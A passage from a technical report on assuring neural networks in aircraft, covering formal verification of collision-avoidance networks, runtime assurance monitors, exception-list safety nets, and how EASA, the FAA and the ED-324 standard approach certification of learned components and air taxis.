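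Properties like these are sanity checks, and a network could satisfy all of them and still allow a collision. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out where each advisory is safe and used Reluplex to look for cases where a network gave an advisory outside its safe region. They found thousands of unsafe advisories in their research networks.

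Julian and Kochenderfer went on to analyse whole encounters with VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells, and use a verifier to find every advisory that a network could give anywhere in each cell.
2. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each of those cells and each possible advisory, calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later.
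4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells includes a near mid-air collision or stops changing.

If the set of reachable states stops changing and contains no near-collision, none can happen under the assumptions of the analysis. The method overestimates which states are reachable, because it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so a failed proof does not mean that the aircraft would collide.

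| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units in each network | 125 | 125 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions put to the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Computing time for those questions | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |

Both systems passed, but only on the assumption that the pilot responds very predictably. The main VerticalCAS proof assumes that the pilot responds to a climb or descent advisory at once, with a fixed acceleration of 12.2 or 13.4 feet per second squared. Julian and Kochenderfer then let the acceleration vary. With a tolerance of 5 feet per second squared either way, the smallest vertical gap when the aircraft lost horizontal separation was 101 feet, just above the 100-foot minimum, and the proof failed when they raised the tolerance to 6.

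HorizontalCAS was more fragile. The proof failed when turn rates varied even slightly, until the researchers retrained the networks to alert more readily. It also failed when they allowed position errors of 5% of the distance to the intruder, because the networks could keep switching between strong left and strong right turns.

Researchers have since produced closed-loop proofs for some of the ACAS Xu networks themselves. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers five of the 45 networks and the logic that switches between them, and reports that the aircraft stayed safe in every proposed scenario.

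### A network that did not turn away

All of those networks learned from a table of correct scores. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a check of a Boeing network trained instead by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in a simulator that rewards good outcomes. The network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, and it outputs a turn rate. Researchers had already flown it in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

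Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analysed the network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The aircraft was supposed to stay at least 2,000 metres from any other, so they examined encounters at exactly that distance in which a turn could still stop the gap from shrinking. For every intruder angle they tried, Marabou found cases where the network failed to make that turn. They also specified the expected response in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach. The network violated five of the six expectations, but it always turned away from a nearby aircraft flying alongside in the same direction.

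The checks examine single moments, so they do not show whether a real flight would reach these situations. A distance of 2,000 metres is also still far from a collision. A plausible cause of the counterexamples is that the training simulator rarely produced encounters right at the minimum distance, so the network had little chance to learn what to do there. Engineers could add the counterexamples to its training.

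### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems. The contest includes 186 checks based on the ten ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of these checks originally took days or never finished. Eleven teams entered, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best tools use straight-line bounds like those in the altitude example, calculate them on graphics processors, and split into cases when the bounds are too loose.

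The largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million parameters and takes photographs with 150,528 input values, but the properties to be proved for it concern small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. Six networks that engineers trained specifically to make proofs easier are a better guide to what verifiers can do with images. One of them classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were only 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, the verifier left 5% of 60,000 checks unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

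The contest also includes a more modest aviation task from Collins Aerospace, three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) used the same application to try out proofs as certification evidence. According to Cofer, the project mapped formal methods to EASA's assurance objectives and checked three kinds of property:

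- Stability and robustness: in the contest version, between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate should move in the right direction. For example, a reading that indicates more wear should never lengthen the predicted life.

EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods need further work before they can handle models with many inputs.

### Writing the property and trusting the proof

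Camera-based components pose another obstacle besides speed. A verifier needs a precise description of the inputs, and nobody has one for "every image that contains a runway". Engineers can set a range around each pixel value in one image, but those ranges cover only the same scene with slight noise, not the same runway in fog or a different runway.

Engineers can describe the camera's movement instead, but verifiers can handle only tiny ranges of movement. In one contest problem, an indoor camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. A benchmark for taxiing aircraft joins an image generator to the steering network, so the verifier's inputs become the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent other changes in the scene. Engineers can then state a property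 in terms of position and heading. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone has to show that these images resemble what the camera will see.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest, eight, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so they may miss some false proofs. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, which would also suit a certification authority.

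Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold for the software on the aircraft. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Katz and colleagues concede that Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, so it cannot guarantee that its answers are correct.

Engineers can allow for rounding by requiring the proof to show that the best advisory leads by a margin. If each score on the flight computer differs from the score in the proof by at most ε, the best score could fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. The flight computer will therefore give the same advisory if the proof shows a lead of more than 2ε everywhere in the box.

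Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, measured such differences on 4,288 samples for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. They could tolerate a difference of 0.008 in its output. With ordinary 32-bit numbers on an embedded processor, the largest difference was about 0.0000007. In simulations with coarser formats that save memory, such as 12-bit and 10-bit integers, it exceeded the limit. They leave a proof for all inputs to future work. Until engineers have one, a proof about the original network does not strictly apply to the version on the aircraft, even if the margin looks ample.

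### Runtime assurance

When engineers cannot prove that a network is safe, they can limit the harm it can do. In a runtime assurance architecture, a trusted monitor checks what the learned component is doing and hands control to a simpler fallback if necessary. The standards organisation ASTM International describes this arrangement for drones in F3269. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture stops this from affecting the safety of the aircraft.

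Cofer describes a flight demonstration with two aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around the other aircraft. A monitor predicts where each route would lead and where the other aircraft will go, assesses the risk and selects a route. The tests included different encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer reports a similar demonstration with a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, in which several different monitors kept the system safe despite defects in the network. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of the approach on drones, in which the safety functions run independently of the unassured autopilot, assess risk in real time, and trigger a contingency either automatically or through the pilot.

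The benefit for testing can be large. If the learned component makes dangerous errors at a rate of λ per hour, the monitor misses a share m of them, and the fallback fails in a share f of the rest, then the rate of dangerous failures is about

λ × (m + f)

when m and f are small. As calculated earlier, testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free hours to support the target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a hazardous failure condition. Suppose instead that they show λ is below 10⁻⁴, which takes about 30,000 hours. The monitor and fallback may then fail in at most one dangerous error in 1,000. Engineers could support that claim with about 3,000 representative errors, injected in a simulator and handled without a failure. The monitor is also ordinary code, so they can trace it to requirements and measure its MC/DC.

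The calculation fails if the same problem affects both the component and the monitor. If 1% of dangerous errors come from a faulty position signal that the monitor also relies on, m cannot be below 1%. The failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target, however well the engineers write the monitor's code.

### Detecting the error in time

A collision avoidance monitor can use a simple check, because it can predict the distance between two aircraft from their positions and speeds. It must also switch to the fallback early enough for the maneuver to work. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the fallback is for one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating at 8.33 feet per second squared, it reaches that climb rate in three seconds and gains 37.5 feet. It then takes another 2.5 seconds to reach a separation of 100 feet. The monitor must therefore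 switch at least 5.5 seconds before closest approach, or 8.5 seconds if a pilot takes three seconds to react.

The garden-landing drone has no comparable check. A monitor that could reliably spot a wire in the camera image would make the network unnecessary. Designers can give the monitor a different sensor, such as a laser that measures the distance to obstacles, although thin wires may be hard to detect with a laser too.

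Another option is an out-of-domain monitor, which raises an alarm when the input lies outside the ODD or looks unlike the training data. It does not need the correct output, but it can detect only unfamiliar conditions, and networks also fail on familiar images. What it detects also depends on how it defines "unfamiliar". A monitor that checked only the range of each input would have accepted the encounters in which the Boeing network failed to turn, while one that measured closeness to the training encounters might have rejected them.

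False alarms are also a drawback. Suppose one landing in 1,000 is outside the drone's domain, and the monitor detects every one but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary landings. About ten of every 11 alarms will then be false, and each false alarm sends the drone to its fallback unnecessarily.

### A safe fallback and coverage for the monitor

Switching helps only if the fallback is safe at that moment. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake. An aircraft that loses sight of the runway can normally climb away and try again, if it has enough fuel and the climb does not depend on the same camera. A drone can hover, but not for long on a nearly empty battery, and it may be above a crowded street. Some encounters may have no guaranteed safe fallback. Julian and Kochenderfer note that their method cannot prove safety when the intruder can manoeuvre as well as the aircraft it is chasing, whatever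 the network advises. Designers must therefore make the monitor switch while a safe option remains, which means interrupting the learned component more often.

The monitor and the switch also need their own tests. Full MC/DC would not show that the switching thresholds are right or that the monitor recognises enough kinds of error. For the drone, engineers could build a covering array with factors for the type of network error, when it occurs, the wind and the battery level. They would then add tests just before and just after the last moment at which the fallback still works. Flying with a deliberately defective network, as in Cofer's demonstration, is a start, but a monitor that catches one kind of defect may miss others. If the monitor is itself a neural network, verifying it raises most of the same problems as verifying the network it monitors.

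*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, examines runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk. It still calls for new standards and certification processes for AI, and for more research into real-time monitoring.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

ACAS X allows a stricter safeguard, because engineers can check the network against the table at every grid state before flight and store each mistake in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system looks in the list first and uses the network only if the state is not there, so it cannot miss an error on the grid. Christensen and colleagues at DLR call the combination of list and network a safety net.

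To find which networks make the whole system smallest, the DLR team tried three kinds of unit, four depths, five widths and two ways to represent the answer, and trained each combination five times. Because the network only has to memorise a finite table, they could safely train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. Ordinary ReLU units did best, in networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units. Training the network to give only the best advisory, instead of a score for each one, cut the typical number of exceptions at least tenfold, particularly in small networks.

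| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Hidden layers in each network | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| States that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (calculated from the rows above) | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

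Christensen and colleagues compare the totals, 4.8 and 222.8 MiB, with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, but ACAS X is a much larger system than HorizontalCAS or VerticalCAS. A plain table that stores one byte per state, enough to name the best advisory, would take about 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS. In these research versions, the safety net is therefore larger than the table it replaces. The DLR team estimates that better storage would shrink the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, although tighter packing would also shrink the plain table.

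The approach may be more useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, so one byte per state would take 1.2 gigabytes. If a network still got 99.65% of them right, the roughly 4 million exceptions could fit in about 55 megabytes. Nobody has shown that a small network could stay that accurate on a much more complicated table.

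Christensen and colleagues argue that, for certification, a safety net replaces the loose generalisation bounds discussed earlier with an exact result, because the combined system makes no errors on the grid. The system moves each real encounter to the nearest grid state, but the method does not prove that the advisory for that state is also right for the real one. In VerticalCAS, 65 altitude values cover a range of 16,000 feet, so neighbouring values are 250 feet apart on average.

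Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that used proofs to cover the space between the points. Its developers divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They added every box without a proof to the exceptions, so a verifier that ran out of time made the list longer but did not make the system less safe. They tried this for only one time value and one pair of aircraft speeds. Both designs guarantee only agreement with the table, so any mistake in the table's model of how aircraft and pilots behave remains in the system.

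## How the European and US authorities judge learned components

Applicants can combine coverage counts, error estimates, proofs and monitors, but an authority still has to decide how much evidence is enough. EASA is writing general requirements first and will then apply them to particular products, while the FAA is starting with a few modest products and expects to develop general policy from them. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the European approach "top down" and the American one "bottom up". Companies like theirs have to satisfy both authorities to sell in both markets.

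### EASA's levels of AI

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority people hand over to them:

| Level | Role of the system | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what a person can perceive or work out | Marks possible traffic in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Recommends a cruising altitude |
| 2A | Carries out tasks allocated in advance, under a person's oversight | Taxis the aircraft while the pilot supervises |
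| 2B | Shares a goal with a person and reallocates tasks as the situation changes | Manages speed in a descent while the pilot handles attitude and trim |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Flies a drone that an operator monitors remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Flies a drone that nobody monitors |

At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority. EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0, for systems that collect and analyse information without interacting with a user or influencing a decision.

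These numbers are separate from the design assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A runway detector that only advises the pilot is Level 1, but it could still need a high assurance level if a misleading display could cause a crash. A small drone that inspects a fenced-off solar farm could be Level 3 but need only a low assurance level. EASA uses both scales to decide which of its objectives apply.

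### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In development assurance, people refine requirements until they can write code from them. Training replaces that step in a learned component, so EASA adds learning assurance, which it defines as planned, systematic actions to show that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on data that was not used in training and tolerate disturbances.

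Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side, code at the bottom and tests going up the right side. EASA's version is a W, because the learned component has to be verified twice, once after training and again after engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer. In outline, the steps are:

1. Engineers derive the component's requirements from those of the system. They define its operational design domain (ODD) and set requirements for the data, such as their origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness.
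2. They collect and prepare the data, and check them against those requirements.
3. They choose a type of model, train it and measure its performance on independent data.
4. They convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft, and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
5. They verify the converted model, integrate it with the conventional parts and test the whole against the original requirements.

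Engineers usually return to earlier steps several times, for example to collect more images after a disappointing test. They have to keep records that let an auditor trace each version of the model back through its training to the raw data. If they later change the flight computer, they must work out which checks to repeat.

EASA also wants engineers and investigators to have detailed information about how the model produces its results, and pilots to have explanations brief enough to use in flight. The system must also record data for monitoring its safety in service and investigating accidents. EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to explain a model fully, and expects them to deal with the remaining risk, for example with a runtime monitor.

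### Limits on what EASA will consider

EASA's 2024 guidance restricts both the criticality of learned components and the way they learn:

| Type of learning | Highest assurance level that EASA will accept at first |
|---|---|
| Supervised, from labelled examples | C |
| Unsupervised, from unlabelled data | D |
| Reinforcement learning | Outside the guidance |
| Any learning that continues in service | Outside the guidance |

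EASA explains that it has little operational experience with these methods, and that no accepted way yet exists to meet some of the harder objectives at the higher levels, such as generalisation bounds for unsupervised learning. In the MLEAP experiments described earlier, such bounds were inconclusive even for deep networks trained with supervision.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give a part a lower level than the function it serves because an independent part backs it up. EASA also prohibits this reduction inside a learned component. For example, if two networks inside the component cross-check each other's runway detections, both must meet the full level.

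Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the rule more broadly, as also preventing applicants from assuming a lower criticality for a learned component just because it belongs to a larger system. If they are right, runtime assurance would be less attractive in Europe, because designers add a monitor partly so that the network can meet a less demanding standard.

### Which European documents are binding

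The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. They reach aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. EASA therefore has to turn them into aviation rules, and most of that work is unfinished:

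| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Mainly through future aviation rules |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance | Applies to a project if EASA refers to it in that project's requirements |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Draft, comments closed in August | Shows what EASA may ask for later |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposal, comments closed in March | Shows the likely general rules |
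| Second proposal | Still to come in September | Would connect the general rules to each area of aviation |

EASA says Issue 2 is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But the document can still affect certification in practice. EASA reports that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which bind the project concerned.

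Proposed Issue 3 is the last concept paper EASA planned under its current roadmap. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, which would include networks like the Boeing one that failed to turn away. A company developing an unsupervised drone can now work from this draft, though the guidance may still change.

NPA 2025-07 is more limited. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning in service. Engineers would have to retrain the model on the ground and release it as a controlled update.

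Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA plans to use the later work to adapt the existing rules for each area covered by Article 108, and then to extend the framework to other areas, such as aerodromes. AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal or issued the second. Until those rules exist, an applicant whose aircraft has a learned component has to negotiate the details for each project.

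Some pilots think the proposals already go too far. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This objection applies to Level 2 as well as Level 3, because a Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions before the pilot intervenes.

Approvals have taken longer than EASA and industry expected. EASA's AI programme manager said the framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first approvals by the end of that year. A year later, EASA's summary of its AI work for Asian and Pacific authorities listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. *EASA Closes In On First AI System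 Certifications* (Dubois) named the likely first uses as warnings that an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by detection of other traffic.

### The FAA's roadmap and issue papers

The FAA held a series of technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap sets out seven principles and no detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them as follows:

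- Use existing aviation processes unless they are clearly inadequate.
- Require assurance that AI is safe, and preferably use it to improve safety.
- Hold designers responsible, and avoid treating AI as if it were a person.
- Separate frozen, "learned" systems from "learning" ones.
- Start with narrow, less critical functions and expand as confidence grows.
- Gain early experience where the risk is lower, for example with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.
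- Rely on standards that industry develops by consensus.

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is compatible with the first principle if the FAA keeps its overall approval process but accepts new kinds of evidence within it. The distinction between learned and learning systems matters for this evidence because a coverage count or an error rate describes one version of a network. These figures would be out of date if the network retrained itself after every flight.

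The FAA considers new evidence through issue papers, which let it study a real product before writing general policy. But other applicants cannot easily predict what the FAA will ask of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI.

A bill before the U.S. Congress that has little to do with AI may also change the process. It would make the FAA publish a plan to improve issue papers, use industry standards as far as possible and create stable policy on certain subjects. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, reported in August that the bill had support from both parties but was still under consideration. If it passes, an agreement first reached in one issue paper could become general policy sooner.

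*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the US report that called for new standards, appeared in June 2026 but covers work done from September 2021 to September 2024. Its recommendations do not bind the FAA or applicants.

### The Collins cruise-level function

The clearest example of the American approach is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the altitude adviser mentioned at the start. Collins used a small neural network because a conventional algorithm, though it can calculate the best altitude, needs a lot of computing power. Collins and the FAA chose a function with minor safety consequences (level D) so that they could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

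Collins began with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, intended use and ODD;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and how it trained the network;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA assessed this material within its existing framework, and the two sides agreed on a means of compliance. They recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements on the grounds that the network was only part of a larger program.

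Bezzecchi and colleagues see the project as proof that companies can certify learned components under existing processes. One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, so this is partly an inside account. They describe the types of evidence the FAA accepted but do not give the network's error rate or the coverage of its data, so the case does not show how much of each type the FAA needed.

It was also a favourable case in ways that may not apply to other components. The original algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for any test, as the ACAS X table does for collision avoidance, whereas people or other instruments have to establish the right answer for a runway detector. Level D also requires no structural coverage, even for ordinary code, so Collins and the FAA did not have to agree on a replacement.

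### A joint standard that stops at level C

Many applicants would prefer one standard that both authorities accept, as both do DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards organisation, and SAE International, its American partner, has been writing one for learned components since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set out best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

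The standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It uses a W-shaped process similar to EASA's and adds a layer between the existing standards. In that layer, engineers would write requirements for the learned component, manage its data, design and train the model, and verify the results. They would still use the current system standard above the layer and DO-178C below it for the software that runs the network.

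According to SAE International and EUROCAE's 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the first release of the standard covers only models trained offline with supervision, and only up to level C. It leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately. An applicant cannot use the standard for a learned component that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels.

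Because of this ceiling, the first release does not need a replacement for the stricter coverage criteria. At level C, DO-178C requires only statement coverage, which a single input can achieve for a neural network. A later release for level A would have to address what replaces MC/DC.

The committee has missed its June 2026 target for publishing ED-324. A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, brought in about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports on reinforcement learning and on worked examples are due in June 2027.

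Once the standard is published, each authority would still have to recognise it before it became an accepted means of compliance. EASA's objections are less fundamental than the FAA's. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support EASA's rules. It also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management, to address the whole life of a learned component, and to reflect a wide range of uses.

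### Process or finished model

The FAA is concerned that the standard concentrates on how engineers develop a model instead of how the finished model performs. It has described six characteristics to industry, and expects applicants to set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples below apply them to a runway detector:

| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
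|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the development data | Average distance between predicted and labelled runway corners |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the detector reports in snow, if the ODD excludes snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Share of runways it will miss in service |
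| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Movement of the predicted corners when the image is slightly blurred |
| Data completeness | The development data cover the domain of valid inputs | Images from every permitted distance and kind of light |

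The case for measuring the finished model is that a good process can still produce a bad network. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different networks, and one may perform worse on wet runways even though the records of both runs would look equally good. Researchers found many of the faults described earlier, such as the unsafe collision avoidance advisories, only by examining the finished networks.

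Some in industry share this preference. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one contributor, Ford, argues for verifying each feature by its behaviour and effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The trade association AIA wants new means of compliance only where regulators find gaps in the existing ones.

The argument for controlling the process is that measurements can mislead if nobody knows how the engineers obtained them. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which misses 5% of runways, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will, by chance alone, miss only about 3.7% on average. A team that reports only this figure makes its network's miss rate look about a quarter lower than it is. A record of every test would reveal this, whereas inspecting the network's weights would not.

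Measuring failure rates also becomes impractical when failures are rare. Simulation may make it possible to run the 300,000 failure-free hours calculated earlier for level C, but level B would take 100 times as many, so measured performance would need strong support from other evidence. An orderly process can remove some causes of error before testing begins, but it does not make up for the missing test hours.

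The committee says its standard already includes performance. In its presentation to the FAA, it argued that system-level requirements would set the performance and data quality the model must achieve, and that objectives would be more demanding where failure effects are more serious. It described safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds. It also pointed to the level C ceiling and the ban on learning in service as protection against the risks of a new technology.

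The two sides are therefore closer than their labels suggest. EASA and the committee want test results as well as records. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which it can't assess from the finished network alone, so it also needs to know what data the engineers used and how they chose them. The two sides disagree about which evidence should matter most, and whether an applicant with excellent measurements should also have to meet a long list of process objectives.

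### Overarching properties

A third approach avoids prescribing either a process or a list of measurements. The applicant argues that the system has three overarching properties, using whatever evidence is suitable:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
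- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

For the garden-landing drone, the argument for correctness might start with the claim that the network judges landing sites well enough throughout its ODD. The company could support that claim with a coverage count, an error rate for each kind of site and a comparison between simulated and real images. An assessor could then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that none of the images shows a garden with a washing line.

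Innocuity is harder to show for a neural network because structural coverage cannot reveal its unintended functions. Engineers would instead have to base their argument on the network's behaviour, perhaps by proving that small disturbances to the input never change the result or by adding a monitor that blocks dangerous outputs.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* applies this approach at level A, beyond the limits of both EASA's guidance and the joint standard. It shows how to trace failure conditions to the learned component, write requirements that address its unpredictable behaviour, and organise evidence for each premise of the argument. The study concerns networks trained by supervised learning, though its arguments may extend to other techniques.

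The flexibility of overarching properties would suit unusual designs, but it puts a heavy burden on assessors. They have to judge whether an argument is convincing, and may disagree, whereas DO-178C gives them the same objectives to check. A well-organised argument also cannot make up for weak evidence. At level A, the applicant still has to find something stronger than testing to support the argument.

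### What would count as coverage evidence

All of these approaches have a place for coverage, but they use it differently:

| Approach | Likely coverage evidence | What the applicant still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | A review of the data against the ODD, and tests that cover it | Bin widths, and the amount of data in each bin |
| Joint standard | Checks that data sets meet the requirements the applicant wrote for them | How demanding those requirements should be |
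| FAA's characteristics | Development data that cover the domain of valid inputs, alongside measured error | Whether to cover single values, pairs or full combinations |
| Overarching properties | Any measure that supports a premise of the argument | Why that measure is enough |

The FAA's definition leaves open whether the data must cover each variable's values separately or every combination of them, and the difference is large. With the DLR bins for VerticalCAS, 100 data points could include every value of every variable at least once, but covering every full combination would take more than 55 million. An applicant could describe either as covering the inputs.

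VerticalCAS shows why the FAA also asks for measured error. Its networks were trained on a table with no gaps in its grid, but their outputs differed from the table's about 5% of the time.

The two authorities' requests also call for different test data. Tests spread across the whole ODD suit EASA's coverage objectives, while the FAA's expected error is easiest to estimate from tests that match the conditions in service. An applicant could address both requests by reporting the number of tests in each bin alongside the weighted error rate described earlier.

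Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that the authorities review some early projects together and use the existing US–EU safety agreement to accept each other's findings. They also advise companies to prepare for the stricter requirement on each point in the meantime. For coverage, that would mean agreeing on the bins with both authorities before collecting the data, because if one of them later wanted narrower bins, the company might need another season of test flights.

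## Certifying air taxis and drones that fly themselves

The level C ceiling on learned components matters most for aircraft with no pilot on board, because lives can depend on the software's decisions. These are mainly air taxis that carry a few passengers across a city, and drones that deliver goods or inspect things such as power lines. The approval they need depends on whether they carry people, where they fly and whether a pilot is on board.

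### Which rules apply

| Aircraft | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Air taxi with a pilot | Type certificate as a "powered-lift" aircraft, plus special rules for pilots and operations | Type certificate under EASA's special condition for vertical take-off aircraft |
| Passenger aircraft without a pilot | Type certificate, with requirements for the autonomy settled project by project | "Certified" category of the drone rules, with approval of both the aircraft and the operator |
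| Cargo or inspection drone that flies out of its operator's sight | Individual permission; a general rule is due on 7 December 2026 | Usually the "specific" category, with approval based on a risk assessment |

Most air taxis are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off vertically and then cruise on wings. In 2025, the FAA published an advisory circular on certifying powered-lift designs. FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance* calls them the first new category of aircraft since helicopters. An industry source quoted in Alcock's (2025) *FAA Clears eVTOL Certification Path with Powered-lift Rules* welcomed "certification by regulation, not exception", although an advisory circular is guidance, not a regulation. The FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* describes a separate ten-year regulation on how pilots qualify and which operating rules apply.

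These rules leave gaps for aircraft without pilots. For example, the FAA's October 2026 draft design standards for take-off and landing sites postpone guidance on sites for pilotless aircraft until the agency has done more research, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026).

Even piloted air taxis are taking longer to certify than their makers hoped. *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a review by the trade magazine AIN, reports that none has an FAA type certificate. Joby, one of the leading developers, expects FAA pilots to start training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026). The flight tests that count towards certification follow that training and typically take six to 18 months.

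EASA's special condition, first published in 2019, has two categories. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over cities must meet the stricter one, called Enhanced. An air taxi with four passengers therefore has the same target for catastrophic failures as a large airliner, no more than one per billion flight hours. The Basic category has less strict targets for aircraft with few seats.

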